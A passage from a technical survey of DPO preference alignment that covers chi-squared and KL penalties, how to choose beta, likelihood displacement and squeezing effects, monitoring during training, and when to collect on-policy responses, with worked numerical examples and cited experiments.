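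HyPO needs no reward model or new labels, but it must generate text during training, so it is less simple than DPO. The experiments compare it with one DPO setting per model, so they do not show whether plain DPO with a larger $\beta$ or fewer steps would have done as well at the same divergence. PPO still had higher win rates than HyPO on the summaries.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, also use unlabelled responses from the policy, but to control the size of each update. Their method, ComPO, refines a model already trained with DPO or a similar method. It uses pairs whose two responses have nearly equal log-probabilities under the reference model, differing by at most 3 nats in the main experiments. At each step, it tries many small random changes to the output layer and checks which ones raise the probability of the chosen responses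 while lowering that of the rejected ones. It then adds up the results to get the direction of the update.

The online version samples responses from the current policy and computes their average log-ratio per token, $\hat d$. It then sets the step size to

$$\frac{\gamma}{1+\rho\max(\hat d-\tau,0)},$$

where $\gamma$ is the normal step size, $\tau$ is a tolerated level of divergence, and $\rho$ sets how sharply the step shrinks beyond it. For example, if $\rho=10$, $\tau=0.05$ and $\hat d=0.15$, the step is half its normal size. Unlike HyPO, the rule never moves the policy back towards the reference model, and it only slows further movement.

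Chen and colleagues prove a guarantee for a stricter version of the rule, which computes the exact KL divergence of each proposed update and rejects any update that exceeds a limit. They state that the theorem does not cover the practical rule. In their tests, the practical rule raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 16.2 to 17.4 for Qwen3-4B-Base, from 12.4 to 12.7 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and from 40.0 to 42.1 for Gemma-3-4B-it. These are single results, and repeated runs of the offline method on another model in the same paper had standard deviations of nearly a point, so the gain for Llama could easily be noise. The largest improvement was Gemma's on Arena-Hard, from 57.7 to 63.3.

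### The chi-squared penalty

Chi-squared preference optimisation (Huang et al.) changes the form of the penalty instead. Up to constants, the chi-squared divergence is the average of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the policy's own responses, which is the coverage coefficient defined earlier for data from the reference model. The penalty therefore grows in proportion to how badly such data cover the policy. In the A/B/C example, a policy that always gives B has a coefficient of 100 but a KL divergence of only $\log100\approx4.6$.

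The change to DPO takes one line of code. The method replaces the logarithm of the probability ratio $z=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with the link function

$$\phi(z)=z+\log z$$

and clips the resulting difference between the two responses. The first term comes from the chi-squared divergence and the second from the ordinary KL penalty. Huang and colleagues keep the second term because a policy that is optimal under the chi-squared penalty alone can give some responses zero probability. The step that rewrites a reward in terms of the policy would then fail.

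The two functions behave alike for responses that lose probability, but differ greatly for those that gain it. Suppose one response stays at its reference probability and another has a reward that is higher by 1, with $\beta=0.1$. DPO's optimum multiplies the second response's probability by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The chi-squared version multiplies it by about 8.8, the solution of $z+\log z=11$. Values of $\beta$ are again not comparable between the two methods. In the earlier example, where B makes up 80 per cent of the chosen responses, the chi-squared method gives B a share of 3 per cent at $\beta=1$, 27 per cent at 0.1 and 56 per cent at 0.05 if C's probability is held at 9 per cent.

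The method's guarantee compares the trained policy with any target policy. Let $C^*$ be the target's coverage coefficient and $\varepsilon^2$ the mean squared error in reward differences over reference-sampled pairs. Up to constants, the trained policy's average reward falls short of the target's by at most

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C^*}+\beta C^*+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}.$$

The second term is the performance lost by keeping the policy close to the reference model, and the third is the performance lost to errors that the policy exploits. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $C^*=4$, the bound is smallest at $\beta=\varepsilon/\sqrt{C^*}=0.025$, where each of the three terms is 0.1. The bound rises from 0.3 to about 0.53 at $\beta=0.1$, and to 0.62 at $\beta=0.005$.

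A developer does not know $C^*$ or $\varepsilon$, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose the best $\beta$ from data. They suggest instead making $\beta$ proportional to one over the square root of the number of pairs, so that four times as much data would halve $\beta$. The resulting guarantee is somewhat weaker.

They also construct a case in which no $\beta$ works well for DPO. A safe response with reward 0.5 makes up half of the reference model's output. Two rare responses, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0, each have probability $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of pairs. A worthless response makes up the rest. With $n=100$, there is a 13 per cent chance that neither rare response appears in the data. The labels then give no information about which of the two is better, and training may favour the wrong one. The table gives the average true reward in that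 event. The reference model's average is 0.255, and always giving the safe response would earn 0.5.

| $\beta$ | DPO | Chi-squared method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 0.05 | Nearly 0 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | Nearly 0 | 0.38 |

At $\beta=0.1$, DPO gives the wrong rare response 60 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for the chi-squared method. With a large $\beta$, both methods stay too close to the reference model to benefit much from the safe response. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to DPO, another common remedy, does not solve the problem in Huang and colleagues' full version of this construction.

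In the summarisation sweep, the chi-squared method's win rates at $\beta=0.05$ were 56.5%, 56.1% and 48.0% after one, two and four epochs. At $\beta=0.005$, where DPO collapsed, they were 50.6%, 52.8% and 51.6%. The method's advantage over DPO at the standard setting ($\beta=0.05$, one epoch) was not significant, so the evidence supports it mainly as protection against a badly chosen $\beta$ or too much training.

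That protection also limits how much the policy can learn from good responses that come from a source other than the reference model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy gives each response at most roughly $1+1/\beta$ times its reference probability, which is 21 times at $\beta=0.05$. The same limit applies to the total probability of any kind of response, so if the reference model gives a certain kind of answer 0.1 per cent of the time, the policy can raise that only to about 2 per cent, however many good examples the dataset contains.

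### The case for a weaker penalty

Wang and Ge (2026), in *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences*, argue that the ordinary KL penalty is already too strict, because it ties the policy to the offline data even where those data are mediocre. They trained a model to write hotels' replies to customer reviews. Their reference model had learnt from past replies by hotel staff, so staying close to it meant staying close to what staff usually wrote.

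One method replaces the KL penalty with a support constraint, based on an estimate of where the offline data lie. The constraint limits the policy to the kinds of response found in the data, but does not require it to produce them in the same proportions. Human assessors preferred the resulting system's replies overall in 71.8 per cent of cases. The system also added missing facts to the prompts, constructed its preference pairs in a new way and ordered them from easy to hard, so this figure does not measure the effect of relaxing the penalty.

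The argument is strongest for external data. The KL penalty treats a response as risky if the reference model rarely gives it. In the A/B/C example, it therefore penalises B most, although the dataset contains more than enough comparisons to judge B. The dataset has no evidence about C, yet the DPO loss does not penalise C at all. A constraint based on the data's support would allow B and discourage C. With reference-sampled pairs, the two constraints differ little, because responses that the reference model rarely gives are also rare in the data.

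KL divergence also measures wording rather than meaning. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (2026) that "Hi there" and "Good morning to you" share almost no tokens but mean nearly the same, whereas "Hit there" is close to "Hi there" in tokens but far from it in meaning. A large divergence may therefore reflect a harmless change of phrasing. Their method, GANPO, adds a penalty on the difference between the final hidden representations of the policy and the reference model. The probability density of these representations cannot be computed, so GANPO trains two small classifiers to tell the two models' representations apart, one for chosen responses and one for rejected responses. The policy then learns to make the representations harder to distinguish.

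Jiang and colleagues report that GANPO consistently improves results on AlpacaEval 2 with modest extra computation. But GANPO computes the representations on the training responses, so like DPO it does not directly penalise the policy's behaviour on other responses.

### A procedure for choosing beta

A reasonable search starts from the usual value for the loss and changes it by factors of about three, because $\beta$ acts through its reciprocal. For the standard DPO loss, this gives 0.3, 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01. For a length-normalised loss, the developer multiplies these values by the average response length. If the best responses are external and have low reference probabilities, the search should include smaller values. Everything else, including the learning rate, stays the same across the runs.

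Each run should save several checkpoints, for instance after every quarter of an epoch. The developer generates a response from each checkpoint to the same few hundred held-out prompts. The developer then measures the win rate against the starting model, using a judge that did not label the training data, and estimates the KL divergence by averaging $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new responses. If these log-ratios have a standard deviation of 25 nats, 500 responses give an estimate with a standard error of about 1.1 nats. At 500 responses per checkpoint, four runs with four checkpoints each require 8,000 responses.

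The following results are invented, but have the pattern that the sweeps would lead us to expect.

| $\beta$ | Epochs | Win rate (%) | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 52 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 57 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 58 | 35 |
| 0.03 | 0.5 | 58 | 60 |
| 0.03 | 1 | 49 | 110 |

With 500 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 4.4 points, so the three best rows are practically tied. The developer should take the one with the lowest divergence, $\beta=0.1$ after half an epoch, because it has moved least from the region that the reference model covers. The developer should then check this choice on new prompts, because selecting the best of many checkpoints makes its measured win rate slightly too high.

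If the highest win rate occurs at the smallest $\beta$, either the grid did not include small enough values or good responses are so rare that fine-tuning on them first would work better. If every run with a useful gain also has a large divergence, HyPO is worth the extra generation it requires. The chi-squared method is better suited to pairs sampled from the reference model, especially when the developer lacks the resources for a careful search. The developer needs to search again if the source of the pairs, the reference model or the typical response length changes.

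## Recognising harmful drift during training

Most training software reports the loss and the preference accuracy during a DPO run. Preference accuracy is the share of pairs whose chosen response has the higher implicit reward. Both metrics depend only on the margin, which is the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards. The table shows two possible outcomes for the same pair at $\beta=0.1$.

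| | At the start | Chosen response rises | Both responses fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the chosen response | −120 | −110 | −150 |
| Log-probability of the rejected response | −130 | −160 | −200 |
| Implicit reward of the chosen response | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Implicit reward of the rejected response | 0 | −3 | −7 |
| Margin | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

In the last column, the chosen response has become about ten trillion times less likely ($e^{30}$), yet the loss and accuracy are the same as when it became more likely. The lost probability has gone to responses outside the pair. Measuring the loss on held-out pairs does not reveal this drop either, because it depends on the same difference.

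A derivation in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) shows why the margin doesn't determine the individual log-ratios. Suppose the policy multiplies each reference probability by the exponential of a weighted sum of the response's features, then divides by a normalising sum $Z$. Both responses in a pair share $Z$, so it cancels from the margin. With weighted sums of 20 and −20, the margin is always 40, but the log-ratios are 10 and −30 if $\log Z$ is 10, and −30 and −70 if it is 50. $Z$ grows when training favours other responses, as it did in Song and colleagues' example with shared features.

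A fall in the chosen log-probability is not always a bad sign. *MaPPO* (2025) recounts an argument that the fall is inevitable, because the average log-ratio of policy to reference probability over the reference model's own responses equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, so it cannot be positive. For example, if a policy starts with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 for two responses and moves to 0.5 for each, the average is $0.75\log\tfrac23+0.25\log2\approx-0.13$. The argument applies to chosen responses only if the reference model already reproduces their distribution, for instance after thorough fine-tuning on them. The log-probability of external responses that the reference model rarely gives can rise a lot, so a fall there deserves more attention.

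The trend in the chosen reward can matter as much as its level. *ACPO* (2026) describes a DPO run on a vision-language model in which the chosen reward rose at first, declined after step 1,000 and ended at about +2, while the rejected reward fell to −25. After that step, the margin could grow only because the rejected reward fell faster than the chosen reward. The final values don't reveal this decline, because the margin of about 27 looks excellent and the chosen responses were still more likely than under the reference model.

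### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for cases where the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls even though training has reduced the loss. Displacement is harmless if probability shifts to responses as good as the chosen ones, such as paraphrases. The paper calls it catastrophic if probability shifts to much worse responses. Harmless displacement is less likely in mathematics, where few responses are correct. Chen and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which DPO reduced performance on mathematics and reasoning.

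To study displacement in a simple setting, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned three models to answer in one token whether they agreed with a statement, then trained each with DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Chosen and rejected token | Probability of the chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
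| OLMo-1B | Yes, No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other spellings of Yes |
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Another spelling of No, but also Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other spellings of No, but also Yes and Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other spellings of Sure, but also Maybe, No and Never |

The harmful cases occur when the chosen and rejected tokens have similar meanings. The softmax model used for responses A, B and C cannot reproduce these cases. It gives each response a separate score, so a step on a single pair always makes the chosen response more likely. A language model instead calculates every token's score from a shared hidden representation. Razin and colleagues prove that training on a pair favours tokens whose output vectors point in the same direction as the chosen token's vector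 minus the rejected token's.

Suppose each output vector is a single number that measures negation, with −1 for Yes, 1 for No and 1.5 for Never. The model starts with probabilities of 0.10 for Yes, 0.85 for No and 0.05 for Never. Training the model to prefer No to Never moves its hidden representation towards less negation. A shift of −2 raises the score of Yes by 2, and lowers that of No by 2 and that of Never by 3. The probabilities become 0.86, 0.13 and 0.003. The odds of No against Never have risen from 17 to 46, so the loss has fallen, but the model now usually answers Yes.

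*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls the general mechanism gradient entanglement. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the chosen and the rejected log-probability. A DPO step moves the parameters along $g_w-g_l$, so for a small step the two log-probabilities change in proportion to

$$\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l\qquad\text{and}\qquad g_w\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2.$$

If $\|g_w\|^2=4$, $\|g_l\|^2=9$ and $g_w\cdot g_l=5$, the change is −1 for the chosen response and −4 for the rejected one, so the margin grows by 3 while the chosen response loses probability. The chosen response loses probability whenever $g_w\cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$, which requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient to be larger.

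### A score that predicts displacement

Computing these gradients for every pair is expensive. Razin and colleagues derive a cheaper measure of the same form, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2,$$

where $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden representations over the tokens of the chosen and the rejected response. If $H_w=(3,1)$, a similar rejected response with $H_l=(4,1)$ gives a score of 3, and a dissimilar one with $H_l=(-1,3)$ gives −10. Scoring a whole dataset takes one forward pass.

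They tested the score by training models on subsets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs. The log-probabilities of the chosen responses fell more on subsets with higher scores and rose on the lowest-scoring ones. Neither the edit distance between the two responses nor the similarity of their final hidden representations predicted these changes. The raw score tends to be higher when the rejected response is longer, so they used a length-corrected version for filtering.

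In their main experiment, they trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse more unsafe requests, but displacement made both models refuse fewer. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and the labels favoured refusals over compliant answers. When both responses were of the same type, the preference model PairRM picked the winner. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama, with similar drops on test prompts.

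For over 70 per cent of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so most pairs contrasted two similar answers, much like "No" and "Never". Training only on pairs of refusals reduced the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of compliant answers.

These models had written their own training responses, so there was no initial mismatch. When the researchers instead used human-labelled responses from a range of other models, the chosen log-probabilities rose and refusals did not fall. Training a model on its own samples therefore does not protect against displacement, and may even encourage it when the two responses in a pair are nearly the same. The comparison does not prove that external data are safer, because the source of the responses, the contrast within pairs and the labeller all changed together.

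### The squeezing effect

Displacement has another cause that depends more directly on the mismatch. After the chosen and rejected responses diverge, the rejected response contains contexts in which DPO only pushes a token down. If each token has a separate score, this push lowers the rejected token's score and raises every other token's score in proportion to its own current probability, so the most likely of these other tokens gains most. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) derives the same proportionality for reinforcement learning.

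The table shows the effect of one step of the same size on a rare and on a common token.

| Token | Before | After pushing down "its" | After pushing down "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.900 | 0.957 | 0.886 |
| a | 0.060 | 0.028 | 0.069 |
| his | 0.030 | 0.013 | 0.034 |
| its | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

Pushing down "its" concentrates probability on the most likely token and more than halves the probability of "a" and "his", although neither was rejected, whereas pushing down "the" spreads probability over the alternatives. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this concentration the squeezing effect. It is stronger when the distribution is already peaked and when the rejected token is already improbable.

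Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models on 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback or the Anthropic dialogue data. They tracked several kinds of response to 500 of the prompts, including the training responses, paraphrases of them and unrelated sentences. During DPO, the log-probability of every kind fell, while the log-probability of the model's most likely tokens, summed over the positions of the chosen response, rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. The most likely tokens need not form a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration of probability explains why models sometimes repeat phrases after DPO. Typical runs are far shorter than eight epochs, so the effect should usually be smaller.

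External rejected responses make squeezing more likely because they contain more tokens that the policy would rarely choose. At the start of training, every pair has a margin of zero, so DPO gives a mistake that the policy never makes as much weight as its most common one. The weight shrinks as the margin grows, but *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) argues that it often shrinks too little for easy negatives, which the policy already finds unlikely. At a margin of 2, the weight is still about a quarter of its starting value.

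Improbable tokens also have larger gradients. In the example above, the squared length of the gradient with respect to the scores is about 1.8 for "its" and 0.015 for "the". Pairing a chosen response from the model with a rejected response from an external source therefore helps create the imbalance that lets the chosen response's probability fall.

### The 3D-properties and gradient imbalance

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, explain the same behaviour through the derivatives of the DPO loss with respect to the chosen and rejected probabilities, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$. Their ratio is

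$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L/\partial\pi_l}{\partial\mathcal L/\partial\pi_w}=-\frac{\pi_w}{\pi_l}.$$

If the chosen response has a probability of 0.2 and the rejected one 0.01, the loss is twenty times as sensitive to the rejected probability. Yan and colleagues derive three properties from this: the probability of rejected responses drops drastically, training degrades into merely suppressing them, and probability spreads to unseen responses. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that the same ratio makes DPO sensitive to distribution shift.

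The ratio overstates the imbalance because training adjusts parameters, not probabilities directly. A given change in the parameters changes a small probability only slightly, which cancels the large derivative with respect to that probability. DPO's gradients with respect to the two log-probabilities are equal in size and opposite in sign, and both shrink as the margin grows. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the gradients for individual tokens have the same scale. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the ratio.

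In a small network with four prompts and ten responses, Yan and colleagues saw the probability of the chosen responses rise and then fall, while responses missing from the data gained probability. The effect was mildest when both chosen and rejected responses started with a fairly high probability, as the model's own samples would. They then trained Baichuan2-33B on mathematics problems, using four combinations of the model's own responses and external ones. For the model's own responses, GPT-4 picked the best and worst of eight samples. The external chosen responses were the dataset's solutions, and the external rejected ones came from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table gives average log-probabilities per token before and after DPO, and the percentage of about 3,000 test answers that earned full marks from GPT-4. The starting model scored 44.5%.

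| Chosen | Rejected | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Full marks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | −0.360 to −0.363 | −0.363 to −0.367 | 47.5 |
| External | Own | −1.431 to −1.273 | −0.353 to −0.425 | 44.2 |
| Own | External | −0.346 to −0.344 | −1.120 to −1.433 | 44.5 |
| External | External | −1.284 to −1.227 | −1.145 to −1.223 | 46.6 |

Training on own pairs gave the highest score, but each score has a margin of error of about 1.8 points, so fully external pairs may have been just as good. The mixed pairs brought no improvement, but this could also be because the preferred response in those pairs always came from the same source. The differences were larger for the 13-billion-parameter model, which scored 32.2 before training, 37.1 after training on "own" pairs and 26.8 after training on fully external ones. However, the 33-billion-parameter model had written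 those "own" responses.

The chosen log-probability fell slightly in the best run and rose in the other three, so a developer who relied on it alone would have discarded the best run. The rejected log-probability fell least in the best run, as Yan and colleagues' theory predicts, but the size of the fall did not rank the other three correctly.

Ma and colleagues simulated the shift by placing 100 responses on a line, with the policy's probabilities peaking at 30 and the annotators' preferences at 70. When the training pairs covered all responses equally, DPO's strongest upward push fell beyond 70. The push depends on the gap between a response's actual win rate and the win rate the policy predicts. At 70 the actual win rate has levelled off but the predicted one is still falling, so the gap keeps widening past the annotators' favourite. When the pairs came from the policy, DPO behaved much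 like a loss with balanced derivatives. The analysis assumes that training on one response hardly affects the scores of others, which excludes the entanglement that Razin and colleagues studied.

### Remedies and their costs

The most common remedy adds a supervised term, $-\gamma\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$, to the loss. At a margin of 4 and $\beta=0.1$, the DPO gradient weights the chosen log-probability by only 0.0018. With $\gamma=0.05$, the supervised term adds a constant 0.05 to this weight, which keeps the chosen response from losing probability. The drawback is that the policy also copies the style and mistakes of the chosen responses, as in fine-tuning. In the refusal experiment, the term prevented the drop in refusals but raised them less than filtering did.

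Adding a supervised term to the loss does not in general fix poor coverage. Earlier proofs that it does are for a version that applies the term to responses from the reference model. They assume that the set of policies is convex, meaning that a model that can represent two policies can also represent any mixture of them, which is unrealistic for language models. Huang and colleagues prove that without convexity, the combined loss no longer has a guarantee that depends only on coverage of a single target policy.

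DPO-Positive adds a penalty only when the chosen response's probability falls below its value under the reference model. In the version in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), each nat that the chosen log-probability falls below its reference value reduces the margin by $\beta\lambda$. With $\lambda=1$, the margin in the opening example drops from 4 to 1 and the loss rises from 0.018 to 0.313 when both responses become less likely, but neither changes when the chosen response becomes more likely.

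Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, instead multiply the rejected reward by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1. With $f=0.75$, the two outcomes in the opening example no longer have the same loss. It is 0.038 when the chosen response rises and 0.100 when both responses fall. They prove that the chosen log-probability is higher after a DPO-Shift step than after a DPO step by an amount proportional to $(1-f)\,g_w\cdot g_l$. This amount was positive for 71.4 per cent of UltraFeedback test pairs. The method usually reduces the margin, so they recommend keeping $f$ close to 1. The formula also implies that the method would lower the chosen log-probability relative to DPO for pairs whose gradients point in opposing directions, so a developer should check the sign of $g_w\cdot g_l$ on a sample from each source.

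Yan and colleagues' Flex-DPO, which uses a smaller $\beta$ for the rejected response, is mathematically the same method. Setting $\beta$ to 0.1 for the chosen response and 0.08 for the rejected one, equivalent to $f=0.8$, raised the rate of full marks on the MATH problems only from 29.9 to 30.1 per cent. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) targets squeezing more narrowly by weakening the downward push on rejected responses that are already very unlikely.

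Ren and Sutherland leave the loss unchanged but first fine-tune on both the chosen and the rejected responses, which raises the probability of the rejected ones before DPO lowers it. This made the model slightly worse at first, with a 47 per cent win rate against ordinary fine-tuning. After four epochs of DPO, its responses won 69 per cent of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60 per cent of those judged by Claude 3. The method suits external pairs whose rejected responses are still reasonable answers, because the policy first learns to imitate them.

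Filtering removes the pairs most likely to cause displacement. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores, and refusals rose. Keeping up to 15 per cent gave similar results, but refusals fell again when they kept more. Discarding at least 85 per cent of a dataset may be acceptable when the goal is a single behaviour, but in general training it would remove many subtle comparisons. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* argues against discarding difficult pairs and orders the training data in a curriculum instead.

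### What to monitor

Ren and Sutherland's fixed set of tracked responses is a good basis for routine monitoring. The developer sets aside a few hundred prompts with their training responses and measures the responses' log-probabilities at every checkpoint, separately for each source. Suppose half the chosen responses are the model's own and half are external. If the external ones gain 0.1 nats per token and the model's own lose 0.1, the combined average stays the same even though the policy has become less likely to produce its own responses.

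| Quantity | How to compute it | A bad reading | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss and preference accuracy | Compare training pairs with held-out pairs | Training accuracy nears 100 per cent while held-out accuracy stalls | Stop earlier or use fewer epochs |
| Chosen and rejected log-probability, by source | Average per token, minus the value at the start | Both fall steadily, or own responses fall while external ones rise | Read new samples, then try a supervised term or DPO-Shift |
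| KL divergence on sampled responses | Average $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over new responses to held-out prompts | It climbs while quality does not | Return to an earlier checkpoint, then raise $\beta$ or use HyPO |
| Concentration | Average probability of the most likely token in new responses, and the share of repeated phrases | Probabilities near 1, repetition, or nearly identical samples | Damp the push on improbable rejected responses, or replace them |
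| Response length | Average token count of new responses, and the share that reach the limit | Length grows much faster than quality | Compare the lengths of chosen and rejected responses, then rebalance the pairs |
| Target behaviour | Rate of the behaviour that the data should teach, such as refusals of unsafe requests | It moves in the wrong direction | Check for pairs whose two responses are of the same type |
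| Held-out quality | Win rate against the starting model, from a judge that did not label the training data, plus tasks with checkable answers | It falls or stalls while preference accuracy rises | Keep the best earlier checkpoint |

The log-probabilities need only forward passes over stored text, so the developer can compute them often. The other measures require new responses, but one batch per checkpoint is enough for all of them. When the measures conflict, the developer should choose which checkpoint to keep by held-out quality and the target behaviour. If the chosen log-probability falls while the answers improve, the fall is probably harmless displacement. A run has still failed if its answers get worse while the chosen log-probability rises, as happened in one of Yan and colleagues' mixed runs.

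## Deciding when to collect fresh responses

After enough offline training, further passes over the same pairs provide no new information about the responses the policy now gives. In the A/B/C example, DPO left A, B and C with probabilities of 0.417, 0.267 and 0.316, although no pair contained C. More epochs cannot correct this because the loss is already at its minimum. If the developer now samples two responses at a time from the policy, annotators will judge C for the first time, because 26 per cent of draws pair it with A and 17 per cent pair it with B. Another 22 per cent pair A with B, and in the rest both responses are the same.

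The new batch also covers B better. B's share of the samples rises from 1 per cent under the reference model to 27 per cent under the policy, so the coverage coefficient of a policy that always gives B falls from 100 to less than 4. With eight samples per prompt, the chance of drawing B at least once rises from 8 to 92 per cent.

### How coverage improves from round to round

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, which Kim, Yun and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, turns this observation into a theorem. In each round of the procedure they analyse, the current policy generates a batch of pairs, an annotator labels them, and DPO trains the policy on that batch alone. The reference model in the loss stays the same throughout.

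Let $\varepsilon$ be the distance between the parameters of the trained policy and those of the target policy, the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. Suppose the target lies within distance $R$ of the reference model, and let $C$ be the worst coverage coefficient within that distance. In the hardest cases, any method that learns only from pairs sampled from the reference model needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs. On-policy DPO needs about $C\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ if coverage is the bottleneck. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, ignoring constants, the offline method needs $100C$ pairs and on-policy DPO needs $2.3C$.

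The saving comes from a recursion. If the policy lies within $r_k$ of the target, a batch of $n$ pairs brings it within $r_{k+1}$, where, up to constants,

$$r_{k+1}^2\approx\frac{C(r_k)}{n}.$$

Here $C(r)$ is the largest coverage coefficient among policies within $r$ of the target, and is at most $e^{2r}$. In offline training, every pair comes from the reference model, so the numerator stays at $C(R)$. With fresh data, the numerator shrinks as the policy approaches the target. The table shows the recursion for $R=3$, $C(r)=e^{2r}$ and batches of 400 pairs.

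| Round | Distance before | Coverage coefficient | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 403 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 7.5 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 1.3 | 0.06 |

These three rounds use 1,200 pairs, whereas a single batch from the reference model would need about 123,000 to guarantee the same distance. With only 40 pairs per batch, however, the bound after the first round would be 3.2, which is no improvement. On-policy sampling still needs a first batch of roughly $C$ pairs, because that batch also comes from the reference model.

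The recursion can also help in dividing a labelling budget. Halving the distance takes about 180 pairs at a distance of 3, 30 at a distance of 1 and 490 at a distance of 0.1. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest that training may benefit from larger batches early on, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when the aim is precision.

On-policy DPO needs a total number of pairs equal to the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C\ln(R/\varepsilon)$. With $R=4$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $C=1{,}000$, it needs about 3,700 pairs, while offline learning needs 100,000. With $C=10$, when the reference model already covers the target well, on-policy DPO needs 1,600 pairs and offline learning needs 1,000, so the on-policy advantage disappears.

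The theorem assumes that the labels come from the true preferences and follow the Bradley–Terry model. It also assumes that all the policies, including the target, are linear softmax policies, whose scores are weighted sums of known features. The omitted constant is at least 52 and grows with the number of features, so a developer cannot use the formula to work out how many pairs to collect for a real model.

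Kim and colleagues also propose a hybrid sampler that needs only two rounds, however large $C$ is. Half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, which they choose so that no response's reward remains very uncertain. In the A/B/C example, this distribution would give each response a probability of one third by symmetry, so the first batch would contain 62 per cent A, 17 per cent B and 21 per cent C. The method requires features for every prompt and response, and a source of responses that the policy rarely gives. Their main experiments test ordinary on-policy DPO instead.

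In the first experiment, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote two summaries of each Reddit post per round, and a larger Pythia reward model labelled them. The summaries kept improving over five rounds. When the model instead trained for five epochs on the first round's pairs, quality stopped improving after the first epoch and then declined. The second experiment trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts. Three epochs of offline DPO raised its length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from 32.0 to 41.3. With on-policy training instead, the score reached 39.8 after one round, 43.2 after two and 45.4 after three. Offline training achieved about 70 per cent of the gain from three on-policy rounds.

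### Earlier comparisons of online and offline training

Researchers had observed the gap before they had this explanation for it. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared online and offline training using the same squared loss (IPO). They labelled four datasets with an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human annotators. They trained the offline policies directly on these labels. For the online policies, they trained a smaller preference model on the same labels and used it to judge new responses. Online training generally gave better results at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and its best results were higher on all four datasets.

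The researchers then tested five possible explanations. To test coverage, they saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and used them for offline training. This hardly helped, except on one dataset of chatbot comparisons. Low-quality data did not explain the gap, because training the starting model on pairs sampled from the final, much better online policy barely improved it. Poor ranking ability did not explain it either, since the offline policies ranked the original pairs better than the online policies did but wrote worse responses. Replacing the loss with fine-tuning on the winning responses left a gap on most datasets, and larger policies narrowed it only slowly.

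The result for shuffled data is hard to reconcile with Kim and colleagues' theory, which assumes that each round of training finds the exact minimum of the loss. Under that assumption, the order of the pairs would not matter, and the shuffled data should have been much better than the original dataset. Real training also seems to depend on when the policy sees a pair. Small amounts of shuffling did no harm, though, so the responses do not have to come from the latest policy. Among the offline datasets, the better ones contained at least one response per pair from the starting model or something close to it.

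In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) compared methods on language models and on simple bandit problems, where each response is a single choice with a reward, to find out when sampling helps most. Fresh samples helped most when the best responses were improbable under the reference model, because each round moved the policy closer to them. When the best responses were already likely, offline training could be enough. This fits Kim and colleagues' formula, since a target that the reference model rarely produces has a large $C$.

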